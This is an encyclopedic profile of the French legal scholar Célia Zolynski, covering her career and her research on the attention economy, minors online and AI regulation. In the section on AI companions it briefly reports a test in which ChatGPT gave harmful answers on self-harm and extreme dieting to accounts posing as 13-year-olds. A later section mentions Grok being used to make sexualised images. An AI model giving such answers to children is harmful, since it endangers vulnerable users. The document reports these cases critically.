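# Célia Zolynski, French scholar of digital law

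## Who is Célia Zolynski, and how has her academic career run?

Célia Zolynski is a French legal scholar who works on intellectual property, digital law and fundamental freedoms. She is a professor of private law at the Sorbonne Law School, part of Université Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne. She co-directs DReDIS, the school's research department on the law of intangible things, and the university's AI Observatory, and runs a master's degree in creative and digital law. She held these posts in November 2025, according to her biography in #1257's *AI Regression or Progress?* (2025), an issue of the university's magazine. Outside the university, she sits on several French public bodies that advise on human rights, copyright and data protection.

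In France, private law covers dealings between private persons and firms, including contracts, property, liability and copyright, while public law deals with the state. A law professor normally belongs to one side or the other. French academia groups private law with criminal law, so a doctorate in copyright is labelled "private law and criminal sciences".

Zolynski specialises in a branch of private law called *droit de l'immatériel*, which covers things that have value without a physical form, such as a novel, an invention, a database or an online service. The phrase has no settled English equivalent. DReDIS, for example, is a department of "Intangible Law" in #1257 and of "immaterial law" in the English profile published by CCNE, France's national ethics committee for health and the life sciences. CNCDH, the national human rights commission, lists her fields of research and teaching as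 digital law, intellectual property, fundamental freedoms and "market law", which is roughly the law of competition and consumer protection.

### Professor or associate professor?

Zolynski is a professor of private law, and by 2018 she already held the grade of *professeur des universités*, a full professorship. The CNCDH lists her as "Professeur de droit privé", and the CCNE's English text has "Professor of private law". Two English-language profiles, #1257 and one in Polytechnique Insights, an online magazine of the Institut Polytechnique de Paris, wrongly describe her as an "associate professor".

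The mistake probably comes from the word *agrégée*. *Numérique et pandémie* (2021), the programme of a conference held that June by CNPEN, the national pilot committee on digital ethics, lists Zolynski as "Professeur Agrégée de droit privé". In a law faculty, a *professeur agrégé* is someone who won a full professorship through a national competition, the *agrégation*. A jury ranks the candidates, and the successful ones often take posts at a university they did not come from. Tristan Azzi, a copyright specialist who later worked alongside Zolynski, came eighth in the private-law competition of 2002–2003 and moved from a junior post at Paris 2 to a professorship in Orléans. Béatrice Bourdelois (2025) came twelfth in hers and became a professor in Le Havre in September 1993.

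The French grade closest to associate professor is *maître de conférences*, which Azzi held before the competition. But the translator of #1257 appears to have rendered that grade as "senior lecturer", the title the magazine gives Stéphane Lamassé, who appears beside Zolynski and is a *maître de conférences* in history according to Observatoire de l'IA de Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne's *Intelligence artificielle et Sociétés* (2022). So "associate professor" looks like a clumsy translation of *professeure agrégée*, and it is poor evidence that Zolynski ever held a lower post at Paris 1.

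Much less is public about how she became a professor. Candidates for the law *agrégation* need a doctorate, so she must have one, but her profiles at the CNCDH, the CCNE, Polytechnique Insights and #1257 all start from the professorship. None gives the university where she studied, the title, date or supervisor of her thesis, or the date she passed the *agrégation*.

### Versailles

Her earliest dated post is at Université de Versailles Saint-Quentin-en-Yvelines, west of Paris. *Penser demain*, a December 2017 leaflet introducing the members of CNNum, the French government's advisory council on digital policy, lists her there as a private law scholar working on data, intellectual property and Europe.

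The cities "Paris, Rennes" appear beside these. Every member has such place names, but they do not indicate employers, so Rennes is not evidence of an earlier university post. The economist Pierre-Yves Geoffard, of the Paris School of Economics, has "Paris, Brest". Zolynski's profiles mention no job in Rennes.

In September 2018 Zolynski was a full professor at Versailles and a member of DANTE, its laboratory for business law and new technologies. No source gives the year she arrived. She supervised Aurélien Branger's doctorate there, which he defended in Guyancourt on 26 September 2018.

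Branger (2018), in *La gratuité en droit d'auteur*, examined the tension between copyright, which gives authors an exclusive right to charge for their work, and the free circulation of a great deal of creative work. He traces this tension to two old theories. The lawyer d'Héricourt, influenced by John Locke, argued that a work was its author's property forever. The advocate Marion argued that the author owned the work only until publication, after which anyone could copy it. The French laws of 1791 and 1793 fell between the two, creating a property right that expires.

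The first half of the thesis is about authors who give their work away. French law allows this but does little to regulate it, and Branger points out that these authors may still expect something in return, so an apparent gift can be part of what lawyers would otherwise classify as a paid transaction. The second half is about free use by the public, some of which comes from statutory exceptions to copyright and some from online businesses that offer culture at no charge. Branger argues that with these businesses, "free" returns to its original role in commerce as a sales strategy.

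The conclusions are Branger's, but the subject suits Zolynski as supervisor because it involves both copyright and digital markets. Branger thanks her for the chance to do the research under her direction. A French law thesis normally takes at least three years, so Zolynski was probably supervising doctoral work by about 2015.

It is unclear how many other theses she has supervised. *Zolynski, Célia*, her entry in VIAF, a catalogue that pools national library records, links her name to dozens of titles. Many of them read like doctoral theses, on subjects including neurotechnology, big data and platforms' duties to consumers. But the entry does not record whether she wrote, supervised or examined each work, and it omits Branger's thesis, so it can't be used to count the theses she has supervised.

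### The move to the Sorbonne

Zolynski moved to Paris 1 shortly afterwards. According to Azzi's CV, he ran DReDIS alone from 2015 to 2018 and then jointly with her from 2019 to 2021. She therefore arrived between late September 2018, when the title page of Branger's thesis still placed her at Versailles, and some point in 2019. The earlier limit is slightly uncertain because title pages can lag behind a change of job, and no source gives the exact date. She was still co-director in November 2025, but her profiles do not name the colleague who now shares the post.

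DReDIS is one of twelve departments in the IRJS, the Sorbonne's legal research institute, which had 121 permanent academics and 386 doctoral students at the end of 2022. The *Rapport d'évaluation de l'unité IRJS* (2024), by a panel working for Hcéres, the national research evaluation agency, lists four permanent academics in DReDIS, the fewest of any department, and 23 in the largest, business and finance law. A department head still has some say over the whole institute, because the heads sit on the committee that divides the budget (€218,000 in 2022) and proposes research themes for all departments.

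The panel credited DReDIS with a good deal of work for its size. DReDIS had led a research project on the commons, or shared resources, and was helping to set up European projects on data and AI through Una Europa, an alliance of universities. It also led the institute's research theme on AI and digital technology, which the departments of business, employment and family law have since taken up. It is hard to tell how much of this was due to Zolynski, because the panel assessed teams and some of the work it considered dates from 2017, before she came.

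The CNCDH's profile describes Zolynski as leading several interdisciplinary working groups and collective research projects, with funding from the national research agency and the state's investment programme. The groups and projects cover the protection and commercial use of data and the regulation of algorithmic systems. The profile also names her as a member of TransAlgo, a project on algorithms at Inria, the national computer science institute. It is undated, but it already calls her co-director of DReDIS, which suggests it was written in 2019 or later. IRJS (2025) lists her alongside a DReDIS seminar held on 20 March 2025 on deepfakes, the realistic fake images and recordings that AI can produce.

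Her main teaching responsibility is the Master 2 *Droit de la création et du numérique* (creative and digital law), the second and more specialised year of a French master's course. She was its director by June 2021 and still was in November 2025, but no source gives the year she took over. According to his CV, Azzi teaches a seminar in the degree on related rights, which protect performers, producers and broadcasters, and on collective management, in which one society collects royalties for many rights holders. The CCNE's undated profile also lists Zolynski as "director of external relations" but doesn't specify for which body.

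### The AI Observatory

Paris 1 launched the Observatory on 22 June 2022 with a day of talks at the Sorbonne. This starting date is more certain than any other in her university career. The university's press release of 9 June, *Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne inaugure son Observatoire de l'intelligence artificielle* (2022), names Zolynski as *porteuse du projet*, or project leader. The university presented the Observatory as a continuation of the research programmes that France started in March 2018, after a report by a government mission led by the mathematician and politician Cédric Villani.

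The observatory's purpose is to connect people at Paris 1 who study AI from different disciplines, and to make their work useful outside the university. The researchers were to compare the concepts each field uses to discuss AI and develop tools that help people understand the technology. They were also to inform public policy, from local government up to the European Union, and to reach students and the general public. Observatoire de l'IA de Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne's *Presentation of the Observatory* also lists the study of new behaviour that comes with mass use of AI.

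In the press release, Zolynski listed nine fields, from computer science and mathematics to geography and art, and argued that combining them would help researchers think about the social effects of AI and shed light on the rules then under negotiation. The most important of those rules in Europe was the AI Act, which the European Union adopted two years later.

She presented the Observatory at the launch with Lamassé and the mathematician Alain Célisse. By February 2025 she was running it with Camille Salinesi, a professor of computer science, according to a podcast announcement from Université Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne (2025). No source gives a date for the start of that arrangement or shows whether she had the title of co-director from the beginning.

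Sources differ on where the funding came from. In 2022 the university attributed it to its *dialogue stratégique de gestion*, a round of budget talks with the state. The Hcéres panel attributed it to Sorb'rising, a university project that draws on the national investment plan France 2030. Both could be true of different years. Sorb'rising was funding some of the Observatory's activity by 2025, since the university thanked it for supporting the podcast.

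That podcast, *Les voies de l'IA*, is a monthly series made with the public news broadcaster Franceinfo. Zolynski and Salinesi take part with the journalist Pauline Pennanec'h, and academics from the Observatory explain how AI affects daily life, how to protect personal information online and how to spot manipulation. The Observatory also helped produce the November 2025 issue of #1257, which Lamassé, Salinesi and Zolynski guest-edited. Its eight articles range from algorithmic art to automated recruitment. In their introduction, the three editors ask humanities scholars to avoid both "naive technophilia" and "dogmatic rejection" of AI, and to examine closely how it affects their sources, methods and standards of evidence.

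The Observatory's work overlaps with her public roles. On 19 January 2026, Paris 1 hosted a conference on AI companions, the chatbots that people use for company or emotional support. The conference programme, Observatoire de l'IA de Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne's *IA compagnons* (2026), lists Zolynski as giving the welcome as a professor of law at the university. It lists her beside Magali Lafourcade, secretary-general of the CNCDH, the human rights commission on which Zolynski also sits.

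## What has she researched and published?

Since 2019 Zolynski has co-written a journal article, a white paper, a book and a legal study of more than 200 pages on the attention economy, the business model in which an online service earns more the longer it holds its users' attention. Across these works, she and her co-authors argue that the law should regulate how these services are built, as well as what people post on them. It is rarely possible to tell which ideas were hers rather than a co-author's.

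In 2019 M. Leroy, F. Levin and Zolynski published "L'économie de l'attention saisie par le droit" in *Dalloz IP/IT*, a French journal of intellectual property and technology law. The subtitle is a plea for a right to the protection of attention. At the time, data protection law covered the information a platform collected, and employees had a right to disconnect from work, though few could use it in practice. Almost nothing in French law dealt with the interface itself.

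Two years later, *D'une économie de l'attention à une culture de l'attention* (Forestier, Broadbent and colleagues, 2021) made the article's idea of a new right part of a much broader programme. Florian Forestier, director of studies at the think tank #Leplusimportant, wrote this white paper with Stefana Broadbent, Mehdi Khamassi and Zolynski to accompany a conference at the National Assembly that October. It is a provisional draft and contains 15 proposals, not the 20 announced in its introduction.

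### How design holds attention

People's choices depend partly on how the options are arranged. A school canteen that puts healthy food at the front will sell more of it. Forestier and colleagues apply this idea, which behavioural economists call choice architecture, to screens. Autoplay starts the next video when one ends, so viewers keep watching without effort unless they decide to stop. Infinite scroll removes the bottom of the page, where a reader might pause. Notifications draw back people who have already left, because we react to sounds and flashes by instinct. The white paper gives an average of 63.5 notifications a day per smartphone user, most of them unwanted.

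Unpredictable rewards add to the pull. The four authors rely on Natasha Schüll, a New York University professor who spent years observing slot machines, their players and their designers. Psychologists have long known that laboratory animals press a lever more persistently when food comes at irregular intervals. Slot machines pay out in the same way, and "likes" on a social network also arrive irregularly, so checking for them easily becomes a habit.

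Companies experiment to find out which features work. Time spent and frequency of visits give designers quick feedback on every change. In 2014, the dating site OkCupid caused a stir by describing the tests it ran on its own users. The incentive is advertising, which at the time brought in 85% of Google's revenue and 98% of Facebook's.

The authors use the word "addiction" carefully, because few users meet the strict definition and they think a debate about addiction alone would miss the more ordinary ways an interface shapes habits. They also don't believe that platforms planned everything. Designers first removed effort from interfaces to make computers easier to use, and some companies only later began testing systematically for what kept people on their platforms longest.

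### Why regulate design as well as content?

The legal reasons are clearest in the most recent of the four works, Zolynski, Debosque-Trubert and colleagues (2025), in *Mineurs et réseaux sociaux*. Suppose a teenager watches a hundred videos about dieting. Each may be lawful and harmless enough for moderators to leave it up. If there is harm, it comes from the recommendation system showing the teenager all hundred in a row.

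Zolynski and colleagues cite a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which simulated a 13-year-old girl in Ireland watching a YouTube video about eating disorders for the first time. One in three of the videos YouTube then suggested contained harmful material on the subject. The test is decent evidence of how the recommender responds to a particular kind of viewing, but it doesn't show how many real children are shown such videos or how the videos affect them.

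Strangers' access to children is another problem that content rules address late. If a service makes a child's account public by default and recommends it to strangers, the child is at risk before anyone sends an illegal message.

Another reason is free speech. French criminal law covers incitement to suicide and the promotion of ways to commit it, but most posts that glorify self-harm or eating disorders are legal. A wider ban would pressure platforms to delete too much, including posts meant to support people who are ill, whereas switching off autoplay doesn't remove any posts.

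The speech objection remains, though. In the United States, the industry group NetChoice has challenged two California design laws under the First Amendment. Critics of the federal Kids Online Safety Act, a bill that would oblige platforms to prevent harm to minors, fear that companies would respond by removing LGBTQ content. The bill's sponsors answered with a clause that lets minors search for whatever they like. Zolynski and colleagues report these disputes without taking a position on the American constitutional question. For Europe, they argue that any measure must be necessary and proportionate, and must preserve children's own freedom of expression.

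### The 15 proposals of 2021

Forestier and colleagues would ban outright only practices that are clearly fraudulent or risky, including dark patterns, which are interfaces that trick or steer people into choices they would not otherwise make. Their draft article for the French Consumer Code would stop large platforms from designing an interface whose purpose or effect is to undermine a consumer's autonomy. They would also make platforms publish risk analyses, for example on users' mental health, and give stronger protection to minors and platform workers. They reject compulsory limits on screen time as a general remedy because such limits treat being online as harmful in itself and ignore what people do there.

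The largest group of proposals would give users new rights, on the model of data protection law:

- A right to the protection of attention would first require platforms to label the techniques they use. Later rules, modelled on those for advertising, could restrict notifications or endless feeds.
- A right to adjust settings would let users decide what their feeds show and how, as the CNCDH had recommended that July.
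- Collective legal action would spare individuals from having to take on a platform alone.
- Interoperability would let someone on one network read and answer posts on another, much as customers of different phone companies can call each other. Leaving a network would then no longer mean losing touch with everyone on it.

Users may not want any of this. Many like personalised feeds, and the authors concede that you can't protect people against their will. Zolynski had already warned in October 2020, on Binaire, a computing blog hosted by *Le Monde*, that the powers the law gives consumers can be a sham, which companies use to obtain consent and collect more data.

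The white paper argues that control has to be easy and attractive, or nobody will use it. For instance, an app should not ask people to choose settings when they first open it, because they are impatient to get started. The paper also calls for public money for research into better interfaces, a public list of tools that help users see how platforms influence them, and a right for people to know who holds their profile.

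They accept that leaving everything to the user would be unfair, so a third group of proposals addresses the companies. Under "accountability by design", services would leave out their most addictive functions by default and make their interfaces take some effort to use again. The precedent is the rule in EU data protection law that privacy must be part of a system from the start.

New duties also restrict companies' freedom to run their businesses, and compliance costs can protect large platforms by keeping small rivals out. Zolynski and her co-authors raise the second problem, and their ban on dark patterns would apply only above a certain level of traffic. They would also combine legal duties with softer pressure, such as a "digiscore" modelled on the Nutri-Score label for food. Fing, a French think tank on digital technology, doubted that anyone outside the companies knew enough to grade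 them. Zolynski and her co-authors suggest that, for now, most weight should go to effects that researchers have already established. They also want public support for collaborative alternatives such as OpenStreetMap.

The last two proposals treat attention as a matter for cultural policy. One would bring more humanities scholars into research on platforms. The other would impose quotas for the visibility of certain content, on the ground that social networks now serve as public spaces. The quota proposal is the least developed part of the programme, since it doesn't specify which content would qualify or who would choose it.

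Several of the white paper's ideas soon appeared in European law. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 regulation on online platforms, bans deceptive interfaces and makes the largest platforms assess their risks. The EU institutions were already negotiating these rules, and the white paper cites the drafts, so the rules can't be credited to it.

In 2024 the same four people published *Pour une nouvelle culture de l'attention* with Odile Jacob, a general publisher. Polytechnique Insights describes it as a book of proposals for regulating the attention economy, so it continues the white paper's project. Its title also keeps the earlier phrase "culture of attention". The 2025 study cites the book among calls for direct action on the design of services.

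### The 2025 study for Anses

Anses, France's agency for food, environmental and occupational health, paid for and published the November 2025 legal study. Zolynski directed it and worked on it with Margaux Debosque-Trubert, Doriane Rettig, Marylou Le Roy and Muriel McCracken. The conclusions are theirs and do not bind the agency.

They asked whether French and EU law adequately addresses the health risks that social networks pose to users aged 11 to 17. They read legislation, court decisions and reform proposals, and interviewed academics, charities, companies and public authorities. They also compared the French and EU rules with those of England and Wales, Australia and the United States.

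Overall, they find that the law is fairly complete on paper but poorly enforced. Reports of sextortion, in which someone threatens to publish intimate images unless the victim pays or complies, rose in France from 1,400 in 2022 to 28,767 in 2024. They ask for more money for courts, regulators and victim-support charities; practical guides for judges and police; and a role for young people like that of Australia's eSafety Youth Council. They also want French criminal law to punish the making of sexual deepfakes of minors as well as their distribution, and to impose heavier sentences for sextortion of minors.

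They find a gap in the DSA, whose articles contain no specific rule on addictive design. The subject appears only in the recitals, the explanatory text before the articles. The rules on recommendation systems are also weak. The largest platforms must offer a feed that does not rely on profiling, but they may keep the profiled one as the default and make the alternative unattractive.

Zolynski and colleagues propose that feeds be based by default only on information people deliberately provide, such as their stated interests or a click on "see less", and not on signals such as how long they watched. They also support research into letting users choose among competing algorithms, as people can on the social network Bluesky.

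Their most contentious proposal would require a company to prove that its service was not deceptive or addictive if a regulator suspected that it was. A company could fairly object that it would have to prove a negative about a disputed concept. The National Assembly's 2025 inquiry into TikTok noted that experts still disagree over the word "addiction". The study's rationale is that users cannot prove the case themselves, because only the company holds the results of its own experiments. That is a good argument for making companies disclose the data, but a less convincing one for shifting the whole burden of proof before the law has defined "addictive".

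The study's sources overlap more than its footnotes suggest. It cites the CNCDH and CNNum in support of the right to adjust settings, and Zolynski has been a member of both. It also draws heavily on the TikTok inquiry, which had heard her at a round table on regulating platforms, according to the minutes of the Assemblée nationale's *Commission d’enquête sur les effets psychologiques de TikTok sur les mineurs*. Agreement among these bodies is therefore weaker support than if they had worked independently.

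### Autoplay and a 14-year-old

When a 14-year-old in France joins a very large video app that autoplays clips, data protection law applies first. French children can consent alone to the use of their data from the age of 15, so where the app relies on consent, she and her parents have to agree together. This limits what the app does with her data but doesn't turn off autoplay.

Article 25 of the DSA prohibits interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise seriously impair their ability to choose freely. Autoplay is not obviously deceptive, so this article may not help her. She would have a better case if she switched it off and the app kept switching it back on. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ruled against Meta for making users repeat their choice of a non-profiled feed every session, and the same reasoning could cover autoplay.

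Article 28 is more useful. It requires platforms open to minors to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security, and the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 recommend turning autoplay off by default for minors. On an app that followed them, nothing would happen after the clip ended until she tapped the screen. She could still turn autoplay on, but the app should not encourage her to. However, Zolynski and her colleagues point out that guidelines have limited legal force.

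Because the app is very large, Articles 34 and 35 also require the company to assess whether its design encourages addictive behaviour and to reduce that risk. They do not require it to disable any particular feature. The Commission opened proceedings against TikTok and Meta on these grounds in 2024, and both cases were still open when the study appeared.

British and American lawmakers have dealt with autoplay more directly:

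| Law or bill | Status in the study | What it means for autoplay |
|---|---|---|
| Age-Appropriate Design Code (UK, 2020) | Regulator's code | Advises against using children's data to extend viewing automatically, and suggests pause buttons |
| Online Safety Act (UK, 2023) | In force | Services must assess how features such as autoplay affect children's use and risk of harm |
| KIDS Act (US, 2021) | Bill | Would ban it for under-16s |
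| Kids Online Safety Act (US, 2023 version) | Bill | Would let minors limit it, with the most protective setting as the default |
| Age-Appropriate Design Code Act (California, 2022) | Adopted, challenged in court | Companies must assess whether it prolongs children's use |

All the European protections for minors depend on the app having her correct age, 14. In a 2025 survey by Arcom, the French media regulator, 62% of minors admitted giving a false date of birth at least once when signing up to a service. If she had done this, the app would treat her as an adult and play the next clip.

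Zolynski and colleagues therefore want platforms to turn off autoplay, infinite scroll, notifications and similar features by default for everybody. Users could switch the features back on, which is the group's answer to adults who might object that the state is choosing for them. The group also argues that the company's current default is hardly a free choice either, since people rarely change default settings. They are more cautious about bans and want research on the effects, using platform data that the DSA opens to approved researchers, before any decision on prohibition.

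France could not easily impose all this alone, because the DSA applies directly in every member state and leaves national parliaments little room to add duties on the same subjects. The white paper had proposed putting its main ban in the French Consumer Code, with a parallel rule in EU law. By 2025 Zolynski's group was seeking change mainly at EU level, through stronger Article 28 guidelines and the Digital Fairness Act, a consumer-law reform then in preparation.

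### AI companions

The study extends the argument to chatbots inside social networks, including AI companions. It warns that children may become attached to these chatbots or receive dangerous advice from them. It cites a July 2025 test in which the Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as three 13-year-olds and obtained harmful answers from ChatGPT on self-harm, extreme diets and hiding drunkenness. OpenAI has since replaced the tested model several times, so the results are weak evidence of how often a current chatbot would fail.

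The AI Act already requires providers to make clear to users that they are dealing with a machine. It also prohibits systems that exploit a child's vulnerability in ways likely to cause significant harm, and the Commission's guidelines give the example of a humanlike system that fosters unhealthy attachment. Zolynski and her colleagues would go further, arguing that social networks should not install such chatbots by default, that users should be able to remove them easily, and that providers should assess the risks to minors before release. They also want an urgent review of which AI features to ban from social networks altogether.

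### The 2026 law on minors

French legislators focused on age. On 26 January 2026, the National Assembly passed at first reading a bill to protect minors from the risks of social networks. Conseil de l'IA et du numérique's *Protection des mineurs en ligne par le contrôle de l'âge* (2026) describes the bill as a targeted ban, the first of its kind in an EU member state. On 20 July, a joint committee of both houses reported on the remaining provisions (Miller and Morin-Desailly, *Rapport fait au nom de la commission mixte paritaire*, 2026).

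Anses was prominent in the debate because of its scientific assessment of adolescents' health, which is separate from Zolynski's legal study. The agency released the assessment on the day a committee of the Assemblée nationale examined the bill. The government relied on it as a review of more than a thousand scientific studies in its written defence of the law before the Constitutional Council (Gouvernement, 2026).

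None of this shows that legislators adopted the legal study's approach. Zolynski and colleagues had warned that age checks are easy to evade, for instance by using a VPN to disguise one's location, and threaten the privacy and anonymity of adults too. Their preference for regulating design more clearly influenced the CNCDH's *Avis pour une conception des services numériques respectueuse des droits humains* (2026), which cites both the study and the 2024 book.

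## What has she done on France's public advisory bodies?

Since 2016 Zolynski has sat on seven French advisory bodies and taken part in a public research project on algorithms. None of them can require the government, Parliament or a company to follow its advice. Her most clearly documented contribution is a 2020 bulletin on disinformation, for which she was co-rapporteur. The two most substantial texts are the CNCDH's opinions on AI (2022) and the design of digital services (2026). The commission adopted both unanimously, and neither can be credited to her personally.

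### Her appointments

Zolynski first served on the CNNum, the government's former council on digital policy, from February 2016 to December 2017, according to her CNCDH profile.

The same profile lists three other roles without dates. CERNA was a commission in which French research institutions considered the ethics of computing research. TransAlgo, at Inria, was a scientific project on making algorithms more transparent, so it had no formal advisory role. The CNIL's foresight committee brings in outside experts to help the data protection authority anticipate new technologies and uses. The committee has no part in the CNIL's decisions to fine companies.

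The CSPLA advises the culture minister on copyright. Zolynski sits on it as a "qualified person", chosen for her expertise rather than to represent an industry or profession. Her profiles list the seat but no CSPLA reports by her.

She is also a qualified member of the CNCDH, which dates from 1947 and has 64 members, including experts and representatives of non-governmental organisations. It advises the authorities on human rights and checks whether France keeps its international commitments. She had probably joined by about 2019 or 2020, because the CNCDH's profile of her still lists CERNA as current and doesn't mention the CNPEN, which the government set up in December 2019.

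The CNPEN was a pilot for a national committee on digital ethics. A decree of May 2024 created its permanent successor, the CCNEN, but the prime minister did not appoint the twenty members until September 2025. CCNEN's *Le Comité consultatif national d'éthique du numérique annonce la nomination* (2025) lists Zolynski as a member nominated by the culture minister. Members are unpaid and independent of whoever nominated them, so she does not represent the ministry. The committee publishes opinions and organises public debates, on its own initiative or at the request of a public authority.

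A Polytechnique Insights profile that was online in June 2026 lists her seats on the CNCDH, the CSPLA, the CCNEN and the CNIL's foresight committee as current, and those on the CNNum and the CNPEN as past. She probably still held the first four in late 2026, although a term could have ended in the meantime.

### Disinformation

The CNPEN published its bulletin on disinformation in 2020, with Zolynski and the computer scientist Serena Villata as co-rapporteurs. A rapporteur leads the drafting, and the committee then adopts the text as its own. Zolynski therefore helped write the bulletin, but it is the committee's collective position.

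The CNCDH took up the same subject in its 2026 opinion, as part of a wider criticism of how platforms rank posts. If a feed promotes whatever provokes a reaction, a misleading or sensational post has an advantage over an accurate but dull one. The CNCDH cites a study of Facebook in which posts that came close to breaking the rules drew more engagement, so the algorithm promoted them more. It wants platforms to link moderation to recommendation so that the algorithm can't promote posts that moderators have identified as violent or discriminatory. It also calls for human moderators and fact-checking. Villata was one of the experts it heard.

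### The 2022 opinion on AI

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed the law that became the AI Act. A year later, the CNCDH responded on its own initiative by adopting 19 recommendations in its *Avis relatif à l'impact de l'intelligence artificielle sur les droits fondamentaux* (2022). The first was to stop using the term "artificial intelligence" in official communication. The CNCDH preferred "algorithmic decision-support systems", because words borrowed from human thought lead people to trust or fear these programs too much.

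It then asked for several outright bans. The draft law barred only public authorities from social scoring, the rating of people by their behaviour or personal characteristics. The CNCDH pointed out that private companies, such as social networks, also hold enough data to do it.

The draft also banned remote biometric identification, for instance by face or gait, but only when police did it live in a public place. The CNCDH objected that people may stay away from a demonstration just as readily if the police can identify them from recordings the next day. It also objected that one of the draft's exceptions left little of the ban, because it let police look for suspects in more than thirty kinds of offence, including trafficking in stolen cars.

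The commission did accept an exception of its own, for grave and imminent threats to people or to vital installations. The CNCDH's press release, *Intelligence artificielle et droits humains* (2022), omits this exception, which makes the commission's position look more absolute than it was. The press release also omits an exception for emotion recognition, which the commission wanted to ban because there is no solid evidence that software can read feelings from a face. The full opinion allows it where it would increase people's autonomy, for example by helping disabled people to learn.

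For systems that stay legal, the CNCDH wanted more duties for the organisations that use them, whereas the draft put most of the burden on developers. If a benefits office buys software to detect fraud, for example, the developer may not know whose claims the office will check or what will happen to the people flagged. Under the CNCDH's plan, the office would first have to ask whether it needs the software, whether the software can detect fraud, and whether the benefit justifies the intrusion on people's rights. If the risks were high, it would consult staff and claimants' associations before deciding.

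Supervision would continue for as long as the office used the system. Regular checks across groups can reveal discrimination that is hard to see in a single case, since a claimant who receives a letter can't tell whether the software flags people like her more often than others.

A person would also have to check individual decisions. EU data protection law already limits decisions made entirely by machine, but it applies only to personal data and has many exceptions. The CNCDH also worried about officials who approve whatever the computer suggests. It recommended training them in the system's limits and sparing them extra paperwork when they disagree with it. Anyone seriously affected by a decision could ask a person to review it, even if an algorithm had played only a part.

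The last major request was for a right to set an algorithm's parameters. The CNCDH had first proposed this right for social networks in its July 2021 opinion on online hate, and it is the same as the right to adjust settings in that year's white paper. The commission based it on freedom of conscience. In 2022 it extended the right to other systems that learn from their exchanges with people, including chatbots.

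### What the AI Act kept

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. It went some way towards most of these requests and left out the right to set parameters:

| What the CNCDH wanted in 2022 | What the AI Act does |
|---|---|
| Ban all social scoring, public or private | Covers both, but only if the score leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to harm in an unrelated context |
| Ban remote biometric identification in public places, except for grave and imminent threats | Bans live use by police, with exceptions that include finding suspects in sixteen types of serious crime; treats later use on recordings as high-risk |
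| Ban emotion recognition unless it supports people's autonomy or rights | Bans it at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Impact assessment by the organisation using the system | Required for some high-risk uses, mainly by public bodies, providers of public services, lenders and insurers |
| Supervision throughout the system's life, with affected people involved if risks are high | Developers and users must monitor high-risk systems, but affected people have no general role |
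| Human check on decisions and a right to human review | Human oversight of high-risk systems and a right to an explanation, but no general right to review |
| Right to set an algorithm's parameters | Left out |

The extension of the scoring ban to companies is the clearest gain, but the CNCDH's influence on it is doubtful. European data protection authorities had asked for the extension in 2021, and the CNCDH was supporting their position.

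The feed without profiling that the DSA requires is the nearest thing to a right to set parameters. But the platform decides how this alternative feed works, whereas the CNCDH wanted users to be able to adjust the criteria themselves.

### The digital omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed to amend the AI Act and EU data protection law in a package called the digital omnibus. The package would remove some duties and postpone most of the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. The delay could last until December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring.

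The Commission argues that lighter rules would make European companies more competitive by leaving them more time and money to innovate. This is partly persuasive, because the technical standards that explain how to comply with the high-risk rules were late. Large companies with legal departments cope with that uncertainty more easily than small ones.

The CNCDH replied in its June 2026 opinion that "simplification" usually means weaker protection. It objected that the EU was rewriting the AI Act before all of it applied and had discussed the changes quickly, without a public consultation or an impact study. These are fair complaints about procedure, but they don't answer the point about missing standards.

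Its more specific objection, which is harder to dismiss, concerns AI systems that are used in sensitive fields but escape the high-risk rules because their developers judge them harmless enough. Under the 2024 Act, the developer has to record that judgement and enter the system in a public EU database. The omnibus proposal would remove the database entry. Developers would save little work, because they would still have to document their reasoning, but outsiders would lose an easy way to find out which companies had exempted themselves.

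In January 2026, users of Grok, the AI system built into the social network X, were generating large numbers of sexualised images of women and children. Before a session of the omnibus negotiations on 28 April, the CNCDH (2026) urged the EU institutions to prohibit AI systems that make sexual deepfakes. The provisional deal that Parliament and the Council reached in May included a new ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The CNCDH welcomed the ban, so it opposed only parts of the omnibus.

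A provisional deal has no legal effect until both institutions formally adopt it. The AI Act's original bans, including those on social scoring and live biometric identification, have applied since February 2025.

### The 2026 opinion on design

On 25 June 2026 the CNCDH turned from AI to digital services in general. Its argument for regulating how services are built, which it applies to adults as well as children, is close to the one in Zolynski's published work.

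It heard from Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and Google, which described their screen-time tools and parental controls. The CNCDH judged these measures insufficient. It proposes two lists, modelled on European consumer law, which already prohibits some commercial practices in all circumstances.

A black list would ban autoplay, infinite scroll, rewards for logging in on consecutive days, and notifications that appear when nothing has happened. It would also cover recommendations based on guesses about users that they can't check or contest, and personalisation that exploits their weaknesses. The EU would update the list every six months.

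A grey list would contain practices presumed harmful unless the company shows that they neither undermine users' autonomy nor cause compulsive use. Examples are game-like features, emotional appeals to keep using a service, and loot boxes, which are virtual chests with unpredictable prizes.

The lists need more work. "Streaks", which reward people for using an app day after day, seem to be on both the grey list, where a company could defend them, and the black list, where it could not. It is also not obvious that autoplay is harmful enough to ban for an adult who likes it. The commission went further here than Zolynski's Anses study, which seven months earlier had proposed only switching such features off by default.

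Existing law may already be able to do much of this. In February 2026 the European Commission reached the preliminary view that TikTok's addictive design broke the DSA, and suggested disabling infinite scroll and introducing effective screen-time breaks. If that view holds, regulators can already act against particular features. They would still have to build a case against each platform, which takes years, whereas with a list, every company would know in advance what it may not do.

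For attention-grabbing features that remain legal, the CNCDH supports a "right not to be disturbed", an idea from a 2023 European Parliament resolution. Users could turn all these features off and would see a warning before turning them back on. The commission also repeats its call for a right to set an algorithm's parameters and, like the Anses study, recommends that feeds rely by default on users' stated preferences. It would require platforms to let outside companies provide alternative ways of sorting posts.

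The CNCDH does not assume that a feed in date order would solve the problem. It cites research in which such feeds showed people more abusive or unreliable posts and fewer from their own contacts. Accounts that post constantly also get more visibility in these feeds. This is a good reason to offer several kinds of feed, but it means that people who use their new right may end up with a worse feed.

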